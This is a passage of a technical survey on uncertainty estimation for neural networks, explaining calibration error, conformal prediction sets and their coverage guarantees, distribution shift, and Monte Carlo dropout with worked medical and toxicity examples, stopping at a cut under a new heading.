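# Conformal prediction and Monte Carlo dropout as uncertainty estimates for deployed neural networks

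## The two methods and how uncertainty estimates are judged

Conformal prediction and Monte Carlo dropout both estimate how uncertain a neural network's output is. Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of labels, or a range of values, that contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times on the same input, leaving out a random part of the network each time, and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. A mathematical proof guarantees conformal prediction's rate if the data meet a certain condition, but Monte Carlo dropout has no such guarantee.

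Both methods address a weakness in the numbers that networks already produce. If a hospital's chest X-ray classifier reports "pneumonia, 97%", that figure comes from the softmax function, the last step of most classifiers, which converts the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. This conversion does not take into account how often the classifier is right. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that users often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence. The output can be close to 1 even for an input far from all the training data.

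### Calibration of probabilities

A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that the networks of the time were often poorly calibrated. It compared LeNet, an older five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This overconfidence comes partly from the training objective. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence towards 1. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while calibration got worse.

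The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose that 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 97% and are right 90% of the time, while the other 40 average 70% confidence and are right 75% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2 percentage points. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. This reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.3% without changing its predicted labels.

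Because the formula uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a second measure, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. In the example above, this is 2.2 points, because the underconfident bin's error cancels part of the overconfident bin's error. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes separate totals for the two directions, which here would be 4.2 points of overconfidence and 2.0 of underconfidence.

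The direction of miscalibration matters because the 2017 finding no longer holds for every network. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found model families whose calibration worsened only slowly on altered data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested newer image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and found them underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of the images with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. The more accurate network was again worse calibrated, but this time because it was underconfident.

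Overconfidence remains a problem, however. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven released networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes and found them overconfident wherever a comparison with the truth was possible, most of all where their confidence was highest. In the same audit, a component trained to output confidence gave calibrated confidence on its training frames but was overconfident on other frames. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that language models become more overconfident as questions get harder and tend to be underconfident on easy ones. Anyone deploying a network therefore has to measure whether it is overconfident or underconfident on the task it will perform.

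A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a program that outputs "10%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another. The Brier score penalizes this. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. The constant forecast scores 0.09, while a forecast that is always certain and right scores 0. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends the Brier score as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The Brier score also needs no bins, whereas the ECE depends on how the analyst draws them.

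### Coverage and width

A method can also express uncertainty by giving several answers. A prediction set is a list of labels meant to contain the true one. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value of a quantity, such as 12 to 18 mm for the diameter of a tumour. The user chooses the nominal level, written 1 − α, where α is "the probability of error we are willing to tolerate" (Gammerman and Vovk, 2007, *Hedging predictions in machine learning*). Coverage is the share of cases in which the set or interval contains the true answer. A method with 80% coverage at a nominal level of 90% is overconfident, just as a classifier is when its stated probabilities exceed its accuracy.

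Coverage means little without width, the number of labels in a set or the length of an interval. The invented figures below are for ten images of skin lesions, with seven possible diagnoses and a nominal level of 90%.

| What the procedure returns | Sets with the true diagnosis | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| The top label only | 7 of 10 | 1.0 |
| One to three labels, more for harder images | 9 of 10 | 1.5 |
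| All seven labels every time | 10 of 10 | 7.0 |
| All seven labels nine times, one wrong label once | 9 of 10 | 6.4 |

Returning all seven labels every time guarantees full coverage but gives the dermatologist no information. A method can also reach the nominal level exactly without being useful, as the procedure in the last row does with sets that nearly always contain all seven labels. Two methods can be compared fairly by checking that both reach the nominal level and then seeing which has the smaller sets. This requires far more than ten cases, because a method whose true coverage is 70% will still cover at least nine of ten cases about 15% of the time.

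An average over all cases can also hide a failure in some of them. If two of the ten lesions are melanomas and the one miss is a melanoma, marginal coverage (the average over all cases) is 90%, but coverage for melanoma is 50%. Coverage for cases with a given input, group or class is called conditional coverage, or class coverage when cases are grouped by true class. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a guarantee of marginal coverage does not imply one of conditional coverage.

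Coverage describes prediction sets at one chosen level, whereas calibration describes the probability attached to a label, so a network can do well on one and badly on the other. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off using the network's past errors, so its sets can have the right coverage even when the network's probabilities are badly inflated. A good ECE doesn't guarantee the right coverage, because the ECE as usually computed checks only the top label's probability. A set that collects labels until their probabilities add up to 90% also depends on the second and third probabilities.

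### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as an X-ray too blurred for any reader to make a diagnosis. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, for example because a disease rarely appears in the training set. More data can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty.

A single averaged probability cannot separate epistemic uncertainty from ambiguity in the data. If ten slightly different versions of a network all output 50% for a scan, they agree that it is ambiguous. If five output 99% and five output 1%, the average is still 50%, but the versions disagree, and that disagreement is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. Collecting more training scans might help in the second case but would do little in the first.

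Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the division is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its input features. For example, if two conditions look identical on a chest X-ray, collecting more X-rays will not remove the uncertainty about which one a patient has, but adding a blood test to the inputs may.

### How the two methods work

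Split conformal prediction, the form best suited to neural networks, uses a trained model and a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. The procedure gives each calibration example a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true label fits the input according to the model. One simple score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label. For a nominal level of 90%, the procedure then finds the threshold that about 90% of the calibration scores do not exceed, with a small correction for the size of the calibration set. For a new input, it returns the set of all labels whose scores are within the threshold. If the network often gives the true label a probability of only 0.2, the threshold will be high and the sets will be large.

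Monte Carlo dropout adapts dropout, a training technique that sets a random fraction of a network's units to zero at each training step. This keeps units from depending too heavily on particular others, which reduces overfitting, the tendency to memorise training examples. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training and use the whole network, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The user runs the same input through the network repeatedly, and the outputs vary because each pass drops a different random selection of units. The average of the outputs serves as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty estimate. Gal and Ghahramani justified this use of the outputs by interpreting dropout as approximate Bayesian inference.

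They illustrated the idea with a network trained on handwritten digits. As they gradually rotated an image of a 1, the network began to classify it as a 5. Over 100 passes, the softmax outputs for those intermediate rotations were so widely scattered that the label deserved little trust, although a single pass could have shown a high probability. In the same paper, they drew intervals of two standard deviations either side of the mean and described them as representing 95% confidence. Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether such intervals cover 95% of the true values.

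Conformal prediction needs labelled held-out data, which in medicine may mean paying specialists to read scans that the network will never learn from. It works with any model, needs no retraining and adds almost no computation to each prediction. Monte Carlo dropout needs no separate calibration set, but it requires a network with dropout layers and many forward passes per input. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots and got a reasonable estimate from 10. The passes can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation. The two methods can also be combined by using the spread from Monte Carlo dropout in a nonconformity score.

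Studies of either method often include a third, the deep ensemble, for comparison. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks. Several networks are trained on the same data from different random starting weights, their predictions are averaged, and their disagreement is used as the uncertainty estimate. They recommended five networks by default, which requires five times the training and five times the computation for each prediction, and reported results that matched or clearly beat Monte Carlo dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard but say the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

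Conformal prediction is the older of the two main methods. In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described a variant of the support-vector machine that gave a measure of confidence with every prediction. A support-vector machine is a classifier whose boundary depends on a small number of training examples. When they tested the variant on telling handwritten 2s from 7s, it made five errors on 100 digits where the standard machine made one, so they combined the standard machine's predictions with the new confidence measure. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split form in 2002, which avoids retraining the model for each new case, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the general theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Gal and Ghahramani introduced Monte Carlo dropout in a paper that appeared online in 2015 and at a machine-learning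 conference in 2016.

### Exchangeability and distribution shift

The conformal guarantee relies on the data being exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in every order. If 500 calibration scans and tomorrow's scan are exchangeable, for example, tomorrow's scan is as likely as any other to be the hardest of the 501, or the easiest. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed archive are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent, so exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent sampling from a fixed population. It fails if the hospital buys a new scanner overnight and tomorrow's scan looks different from the other 500.

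Such a difference between the calibration data and the data in use is a distribution shift. Three kinds recur in the literature, and each has a counterpart in medical imaging:

- Covariate shift changes the inputs but not their relation to the labels. Hekler and colleagues simulated something close to it by adding noise, blur, black corners and stray characters to photographs of skin lesions. The diagnosis attached to each photograph stayed the same.
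- Label shift changes how common each class is, while the images within a class look as they did before. A pneumonia classifier might go from a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease to a winter emergency ward where 40% do.
- Joint shift changes both the inputs and their relation to the labels. An example would be a breast clinic that replaces its ultrasound machine and, in the same month, begins to label lesions by biopsy result instead of by the radiologist's reading.

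Real changes rarely fit one description exactly. Heavy blur, for instance, changes the images, but it can also remove the detail that distinguished two diagnoses, which changes the relation between image and label.

Distribution shift can make any correction fitted on old data less reliable, including temperature scaling. When Hekler and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it to heavily corrupted ones, the calibration error of EVA, one of the newer networks, was 0.034 higher than without correction. EVA had been underconfident on the ordinary photographs, and corruption raised its confidence relative to its accuracy, which brought the two closer together without any correction. Corruption had no such benefit on the skin photographs, where calibration error rose along with classification error in every type of network they tested.

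## What conformal prediction guarantees for exchangeable data

Split conformal prediction reaches the nominal coverage level on average, for any network and any data distribution, provided that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable. But this average is taken over all possible calibration sets and new cases, so a hospital with one calibration set and one patient to treat can still get lower coverage.

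### The algorithm

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the split form as the most widely used version of conformal prediction. It has five steps:

1. Train the network on one part of the labelled data and then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y) for an answer y to an input x.
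3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples, and sort the n scores.
4. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose that a hospital has nine calibration scans and wants 80% coverage, so α = 0.2. Its network gives probabilities for pneumonia, bronchitis and a healthy chest, and the score of a label is 1 minus its probability. The true labels of the nine scans have these scores, in order:

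0.04, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.26, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62, 0.91

Here k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.62. A label enters the set if its score is at most 0.62, which means its probability is at least 0.38. A new scan with probabilities of 0.52 for pneumonia, 0.40 for bronchitis and 0.08 for a healthy chest gets the set {pneumonia, bronchitis}. A scan with 0.90 for pneumonia gets that label alone. If the three probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the set is empty, which counts as a miss. An implementation can return the most probable label instead of an empty set, which can raise coverage but never lower it.

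The formula for k contains n + 1 because it counts the new case as well as the n calibration cases. For the threshold to be finite, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With nine calibration scores, the threshold at a nominal level of 90% is the largest score. At 95%, k is 10, but there is no tenth score, so the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains every label.

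### Why the coverage holds

A set contains the true label exactly when the true label's score is at or below the threshold, so coverage depends only on where the new scan's score falls among the calibration scores. In the example, if the nine calibration scans and the new scan are exchangeable, their ten scores are too, because the same fixed formula produced all of them. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the ten. It is below the eighth smallest calibration score exactly when it is one of the eight smallest of the ten, which has a probability of 8/10.

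With n calibration examples, the same argument gives a probability of k/(n + 1). Rounding up makes k at least (n + 1)(1 − α) but less than one above it. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 500 calibration examples, coverage at a nominal level of 90% is between 90% and 90.2%. The lower bound holds even if some scores are tied, but the upper bound requires scores with a continuous distribution, so that ties have zero probability. If a network gave every label of every scan the same score, every prediction set would contain every label and coverage would be 100%. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a user can always break ties by adding a little random noise to the scores.

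This argument does not depend on the network's accuracy, so a bad network still gives valid coverage, but its sets are large. If the scores were noise, each of seven possible diagnoses would have a 90% chance of entering the set, so the average set would hold 6.3 of the seven labels. A network that predicted a diameter of 15 mm for every tumour would produce the same interval around 15 mm for every patient, wide enough to contain about 90% of all tumour diameters.

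### Choosing a score

The guarantee holds for any score, but the score determines how wide the sets are and which cases get the wide ones. For a numerical answer, the simplest score is the absolute residual, the distance between the true value and the network's prediction. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use it as their standard case:

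s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|

If the threshold is 3 mm and the network predicts a diameter of 15 mm, the interval is 12 to 18 mm. Every other patient's interval also extends 3 mm either side of the prediction. This works well if the errors have a similar distribution for every patient. Barber and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Lei and colleagues showing that the intervals approach the shortest valid length as the data grow, provided the errors share one symmetric distribution that peaks at zero and the network's predictions converge on the true mean. If large tumours are harder to measure than small ones, however, intervals of a single width are too wide for the small tumours and too narrow for the large ones.

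Conformalised quantile regression lets the width vary. For a nominal level of 90%, the network learns two outputs, a lower value that 5% of outcomes should fall below and an upper value that 5% should exceed. Its training loss is lopsided. When the network learns the upper value, an outcome 1 mm above the output costs 19 times as much as an outcome 1 mm below it, which pushes the output up to roughly the 95% point. The interval between the two outputs may still have the wrong coverage, so the conformal step corrects it with the score

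s(x, y) = max{lower(x) − y, y − upper(x)}

The score is the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, and it is negative for a value inside. If the network gives 11 to 17 mm and the tumour measures 18.5 mm, the score is 1.5. If it measures 13 mm, the score is −2. The procedure then moves both ends outwards by the threshold. A threshold of 0.8 widens 11–17 mm to 10.2–17.8 mm. A threshold of −0.5 narrows the original interval to 11.5–16.5 mm, because the network's intervals were too wide.

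With a dropout network, a user can also divide the residual by an uncertainty estimate u(x), such as the spread of the outputs over Monte Carlo dropout passes. The interval is then the prediction plus or minus the threshold times u(x). With a threshold of 1.8, a scan with a spread of 2 mm gets an interval of ±3.6 mm, and one with a spread of 0.5 mm gets ±0.9 mm. If the spread is three times too small everywhere, the threshold is three times as large and the intervals stay the same. Conformal calibration therefore corrects the overall scale of the spread, but it can't correct a wrong ranking of easy and hard cases. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantile regression where possible, because the spread isn't necessarily related to the quantiles needed for an interval.

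For classification, the score in the hospital example (1 minus the label's probability) gives the smallest sets on average. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, it also tends to give too little coverage to hard groups of cases and too much to easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets are meant to avoid this. Their score is the sum of the probabilities from the most probable label down to and including the true one. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and the true label is the second most probable, the score is 0.80.

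For a new input, the procedure adds labels in the same order until their total probability reaches the threshold. If the network's probabilities were perfect, the threshold for 90% coverage would be about 0.90, and the set would contain the first three of the four labels above, which total 0.95. If the network is overconfident, the true label is often further down the list than the probabilities imply, so the calibration scores are higher and the threshold rises. With a threshold of 0.97, the set would contain all four labels.

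Angelopoulos and Bates also take the score from a Bayesian model, using the probability density that the model gives to each possible answer. If the model's assumptions are right, this score gives the smallest sets on average of any conformal procedure with the same coverage. The coverage guarantee holds even if the assumptions are wrong, though the sets may then be larger than necessary.

### Coverage with one particular calibration set

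The probability in the guarantee is taken over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. If many hospitals each drew their own calibration set and applied the resulting threshold to one new patient, at least 90% of the prediction sets would contain the true answer. Most hospitals, however, calibrate once and use the same threshold for thousands of patients. If the calibration scans happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low for all of those patients.

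The size of this effect can be calculated from the same ranks if the cases are independent draws from one population and the scores have no ties. Each calibration score has a percentile, the share of the population with a lower score. These percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The coverage of a fixed threshold is the threshold's percentile, so it is distributed like the k-th smallest of n independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean k/(n + 1) and variance k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)). The table gives the results for a nominal level of 90%.

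| Calibration cases | Score used as threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19th smallest | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 78% to 98% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 90.0% | 3.0 points | 85% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |

With 99 calibration cases, about 46% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 90%. A larger calibration set barely changes that share, but it makes the shortfalls much smaller. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

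Measuring coverage on a test set adds further noise. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is 1.3 points. A single measurement of 88% therefore doesn't indicate a software error or a change in the data, but 84% would.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object that the conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets that the user never saw. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes's example of an astronaut about to leave for Mars, who would rather know the probability that this spacecraft will last the journey than the average life of an imaginary population of spacecraft. Snell and Griffiths therefore start from the calibration data the user has and treat the population it came from as unknown.

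The n calibration losses, sorted by size, divide the population into n + 1 groups of unknown size. Before anyone looks at the values, every way of dividing 100% among the n + 1 groups is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the losses. Statisticians call this a flat Dirichlet distribution. Snell and Griffiths then assume the worst within each group, namely that every case has a loss as high as the group's upper limit. The result is a distribution for an upper limit on the expected loss:

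L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + U₂ℓ₍₂₎ + … + Uₙ₊₁ℓ₍ₙ₊₁₎

The U's are the unknown group sizes, the ℓ's are the sorted losses, and the last ℓ is the highest possible loss. For prediction sets, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With the k-th smallest score as the threshold, the mean of L⁺ is 1 − k/(n + 1). Requiring this mean to be at most α gives k ≥ (n + 1)(1 − α), which is the split conformal rule. Split conformal prediction therefore controls the mean of L⁺ but not its spread.

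Snell and Griffiths propose a stricter rule, under which L⁺ must be at most α with a probability of, say, 95%. For plain coverage, L⁺ has the distribution of one minus the Beta-distributed coverage described earlier, so the effect of the rule is easy to calculate. With 99 calibration cases and a nominal level of 90%, the rule requires the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which raises average coverage to 95% and widens the prediction sets. With 1,000 cases, roughly the 916th smallest score is enough, and average coverage rises only to 91.5%.

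A simulation with only ten calibration examples and a permitted loss of 0.4 compared a stricter rule with conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from misses to other losses, such as the share of objects in a photograph that a set leaves out. Conformal risk control chose a threshold with too high an expected loss in 20.92% of 10,000 trials, while the stricter rule did so in 0.11%. The conformal guarantee still held, since the average loss over the trials was 0.34. The stricter rule had an average loss of 0.18, less than half the permitted loss, so it was far more cautious than necessary with so few examples.

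The stricter rule enlarged the prediction sets much less on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that each contain several labelled objects, with 1,000 photographs for calibration. Conformal risk control exceeded the permitted loss in 43.76% of trials, with an average of 2.93 labels per set. The stricter rule exceeded it in 5.11% of trials, with an average of 3.04 labels. For users who calibrate once, this reduction seems worth about a tenth of a label more per set. The stricter rule still requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and needs a known upper limit on the loss.

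### Marginal and conditional coverage

Even if a particular calibration set gives exactly 90% coverage, that figure is an average over all cases. Suppose nine tenths of a clinic's scans are healthy and one tenth show pneumonia. If the prediction sets have 95% coverage for healthy scans and 45% for pneumonia, marginal coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The clinic meets its 90% target even though the prediction sets omit the true diagnosis for 55% of pneumonia scans.

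Such gaps arise easily because all cases share one threshold. A network trained on few pneumonia scans may give the right label a low probability on those scans, which gives them high nonconformity scores. But nine tenths of the calibration scores come from healthy scans, so those scores largely determine the threshold.

If an epidemic makes the two classes equally common, marginal coverage falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%, even though the network, the threshold and the coverage within each class stay the same. A clinic that had checked only marginal coverage would have had no warning of this drop.

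Angelopoulos and Bates recommend two checks for such gaps. The first is to compute coverage for each group of interest, such as each age band, and report the lowest figure. The second, for data with no obvious groups, is to group the cases by the size of their prediction sets and again report the lowest coverage. If one-label sets contain the true label 80% of the time and larger sets contain it 97% of the time, the procedure is overconfident on the cases where it appears most certain. Both checks need enough cases in every group, for the same reasons that calibration does.

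### Why conditional coverage is impossible without assumptions

The obvious demand is 90% coverage for every possible input x:

P(the set contains Y | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for all distributions. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014) for numerical answers. If a method has conditional coverage for every distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs that occur with positive probability. This is because a calibration set almost never contains a case with exactly the same x as the new input. Without further assumptions, the outcomes at that x could be completely different from those at neighbouring inputs, and no amount of data would reveal it.

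Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. An example is 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to use intervals with a marginal coverage of 1 − αδ, here 99.5%. These intervals miss at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if all the misses fall in one group that contains 10% of patients, they miss at most 5% of that group.

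Their main theorem is that no method can do much better than this. If L(c) is the shortest average length that achieves marginal coverage c under a known distribution, the lower limit for the average length is close to L(1 − αδ). (The exact limit also allows for methods that randomly return some empty intervals and widen the others.) If outcomes are normally distributed around the prediction, with the same spread for every patient, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side and a 99.5% interval extends 2.81. The weaker requirement therefore makes the intervals 43% longer, or 78% longer if it also covers groups that contain only 1% of patients. In this example the ordinary 95% interval already has 95% coverage for every patient, so the extra length is protection against other distributions that the data cannot rule out.

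The proof relies on groups nobody would think to define. Suppose the intervals predict how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, and consider the patients whose response will be extreme given their medical records. Their outcomes make them unusual, so in a continuous population no rule based on the records alone identifies them. But in a very large finite population where every patient has a unique record, a list of records does identify them. They are then a group defined by inputs, so a method that works for all distributions and all groups of that size must cover 95% of them.

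A sample of a few hundred patients looks the same whether it comes from the finite population or the continuous one, since almost no patient would appear in it twice. Barber and colleagues show that the difference in probability is at most of the order n²/M, where n is the sample size and M is the size of the finite population, which can be as large as one likes. The method's intervals must therefore nearly always cover the extreme outcomes in the continuous population too, which makes them very long.

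The theorem applies only to inputs with a continuous distribution, such as images or laboratory values, so it does not rule out conditional coverage for inputs with a few possible values that many patients share. It also covers only methods that work without assumptions about the data. If nearby inputs have similar outcomes, some methods approach conditional coverage as the data grow, but their users have to trust that assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reports that *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* had already established a form of the impossibility in 2005, and lists later work that accepts extra assumptions in return for approximate conditional coverage. For example, Zhang and Candès (2024) assume that the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

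### Separate thresholds for classes and groups

The theorem also allows guarantees for groups the user names in advance. The simplest approach is Mondrian calibration, which sorts the calibration scores by class or group and computes a separate threshold for each. The rank argument then applies within each group, so each has its own guarantee. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) traces the idea to the same 2005 book and connects it with Bayesian hierarchical models, in which data are also exchangeable within groups but not between them.

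To apply a separate threshold to each patient group, such as an age band, the user must be able to tell the group from the input. Class thresholds don't require knowing the true class, because the procedure compares the score of "pneumonia" with the pneumonia threshold and the score of "healthy" with the healthy threshold, and keeps each label that passes.

In the two-class example, Mondrian calibration would raise pneumonia coverage from 45% to 90% and lower the coverage of healthy scans from 95% to 90%. Marginal coverage would then stay at 90% in an epidemic, as long as the scans within each class remained like those in the calibration set. The pneumonia threshold has to be high enough to include the pneumonia label even when the network gives it a low probability, so many healthy scans will get sets containing both labels. This can be the right choice for a clinic, since a doctor can more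 easily rule out a diagnosis in the set than think of one that is missing.

Mondrian calibration also needs more data, because each group must meet the minimum size. Suppose a dermatology clinic has 1,000 calibration photographs, of which 20 show melanoma. Marginal coverage is accurate to about a percentage point, but the melanoma threshold depends on only 20 scores. As the table shows, melanoma coverage has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and it falls below 78% for one calibration set in twenty. At a nominal level of 99%, 20 cases are too few to set any threshold, so "melanoma" would appear in every prediction set. A classifier with 1,000 classes, such as one for ImageNet, would need at least 9,000 calibration images for a 90% level, and about a million to get 1,000 in each class.

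Groups can also overlap. A patient may be under 25, female and diabetic, and a user may want valid coverage for all three groups. Barber and colleagues propose computing a threshold for every group the patient belongs to and using the largest. For any collection of groups fixed in advance, this guarantees coverage for each group that meets the chosen minimum size. Whether the intervals are short enough to be useful depends on how rich the collection is, which they measure by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way.

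If the groups can separate 2n + 2 points in every possible way, for almost any choice of the points, the intervals cannot be better than the crude solution. If the collection's dimension is much smaller than δn/log²(n), the intervals can be nearly as short as possible, at least when the errors have the same distribution for everyone. One natural collection contains every group of inputs within some distance of a given input. If each input consists of d numbers, this collection has dimension d + 1, which is small enough for a medical record with ten entries. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so groups of photographs with similar pixels are too rich a collection if there are fewer than about 75,000 labelled examples. Barber and colleagues leave open how to compute such intervals efficiently.

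Later papers look for guarantees between the two extremes of marginal and fully conditional coverage, among them *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), by Bairaktari and colleagues, handles groups that depend on the input and the label together, such as young patients with pneumonia. The groups may overlap, and the method can also weight cases continuously instead of sorting them into groups. Its theorem limits the worst weighted gap between actual and nominal coverage. With n independent calibration examples and weights built from d basic functions, the expected value of the worst gap is at most

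C√(d/n) + d/n

where C is a fixed constant. Four times as much calibration data therefore roughly halves the limit, and four times as many groups roughly doubles it.

For a single group, the weighted gap is the group's gap in coverage multiplied by its share of the population. A weighted gap of one percentage point allows a gap of two points in a group that makes up half of all patients, but 20 points in a group that makes up 5%. The theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee for rare groups, so it doesn't remove the need for enough data from each group, which is explicit in Mondrian calibration. Its limit is also an average over calibration sets, as in ordinary conformal prediction, and the theorem doesn't give a value for C, so a user can't calculate the limit as a percentage for a given clinic.

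### When developers reuse the calibration data

The guarantee can fail before a system receives any new data if its developers also use the calibration set for another purpose. In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) trained networks to predict 11 kinds of toxicity from a molecule's structure. They ran each molecule through the network 30 times with dropout on, averaged the probabilities, and applied split conformal prediction to the average, with α = 0.05 and a separate threshold for each kind of toxicity. They reported the spread of the 30 outputs alongside the prediction sets but did not use it to build them.

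Strømme and colleagues used the same validation molecules to choose the best version of the network saved during training, to fit the temperature that rescales its outputs, and to compute the conformal thresholds. They state that the coverage guarantee therefore "does not strictly apply", and they treat 95% coverage as a target.

The rank argument requires a network that treats calibration molecules and new molecules alike. Strømme and colleagues chose this network partly because it did well on the calibration molecules, so its scores for them are probably a little lower than its scores for new ones. The threshold is then too low, and the sets contain the true label less often than claimed. In the extreme case, where a developer calibrates on the training data, a network that had memorised those data would give scores near 0, and the sets would be far too small. Fitting a single temperature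 should do much less harm, and choosing among saved versions does more harm the more versions there are. Strømme and colleagues published no coverage figures, so the size of the error in ToxLens is unknown.

Strømme and colleagues published the share of molecules that received one label and the share that received both "toxic" and "non-toxic". For acute oral toxicity, only 20.40% received a single label. For binding to part of the oestrogen receptor, every molecule did, but such binding is rare, so single labels alone don't show that a model can identify the molecules that bind. In a separate public test set that they also used, 20 of 599 molecules were active. A program that labelled every molecule "inactive" would achieve 96.7% coverage on that set with one label per molecule, but would miss every active one. Strømme and colleagues caution that their percentages do not measure accuracy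 or coverage.

Developers can avoid using the same validation data twice by choosing the network on one half and computing the threshold on the other. With 1,000 validation cases, this leaves 500 for calibration, and the standard deviation of coverage at a 90% level rises only from 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. Halving the data matters more for a rare class with 20 cases, which would have only 10 left for calibration.

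In ToxLens, a separate calibration set would probably not have restored the full guarantee. Strømme and colleagues grouped similar molecules into clusters and assigned whole clusters to training, validation or testing, so that they could test their networks on unfamiliar chemistry. Many calibration molecules therefore have close relatives in the calibration set, but test molecules do not, so calibration and test molecules are not exchangeable. A random split would make them exchangeable, but the guarantee would then apply only to molecules like those already in the collection, and chemists use such models largely to screen new ones.

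## What theory says about coverage after the data change

The coverage of split conformal prediction can fall below its nominal level when new cases differ from the calibration cases, because the rank-based proof of coverage assumes that all the cases are exchangeable. A user who knows how far the scores have shifted can still bound the loss of coverage. If the user knows what kind of change occurred, correcting the threshold can sometimes restore the nominal level without new labels.

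### How far coverage can fall

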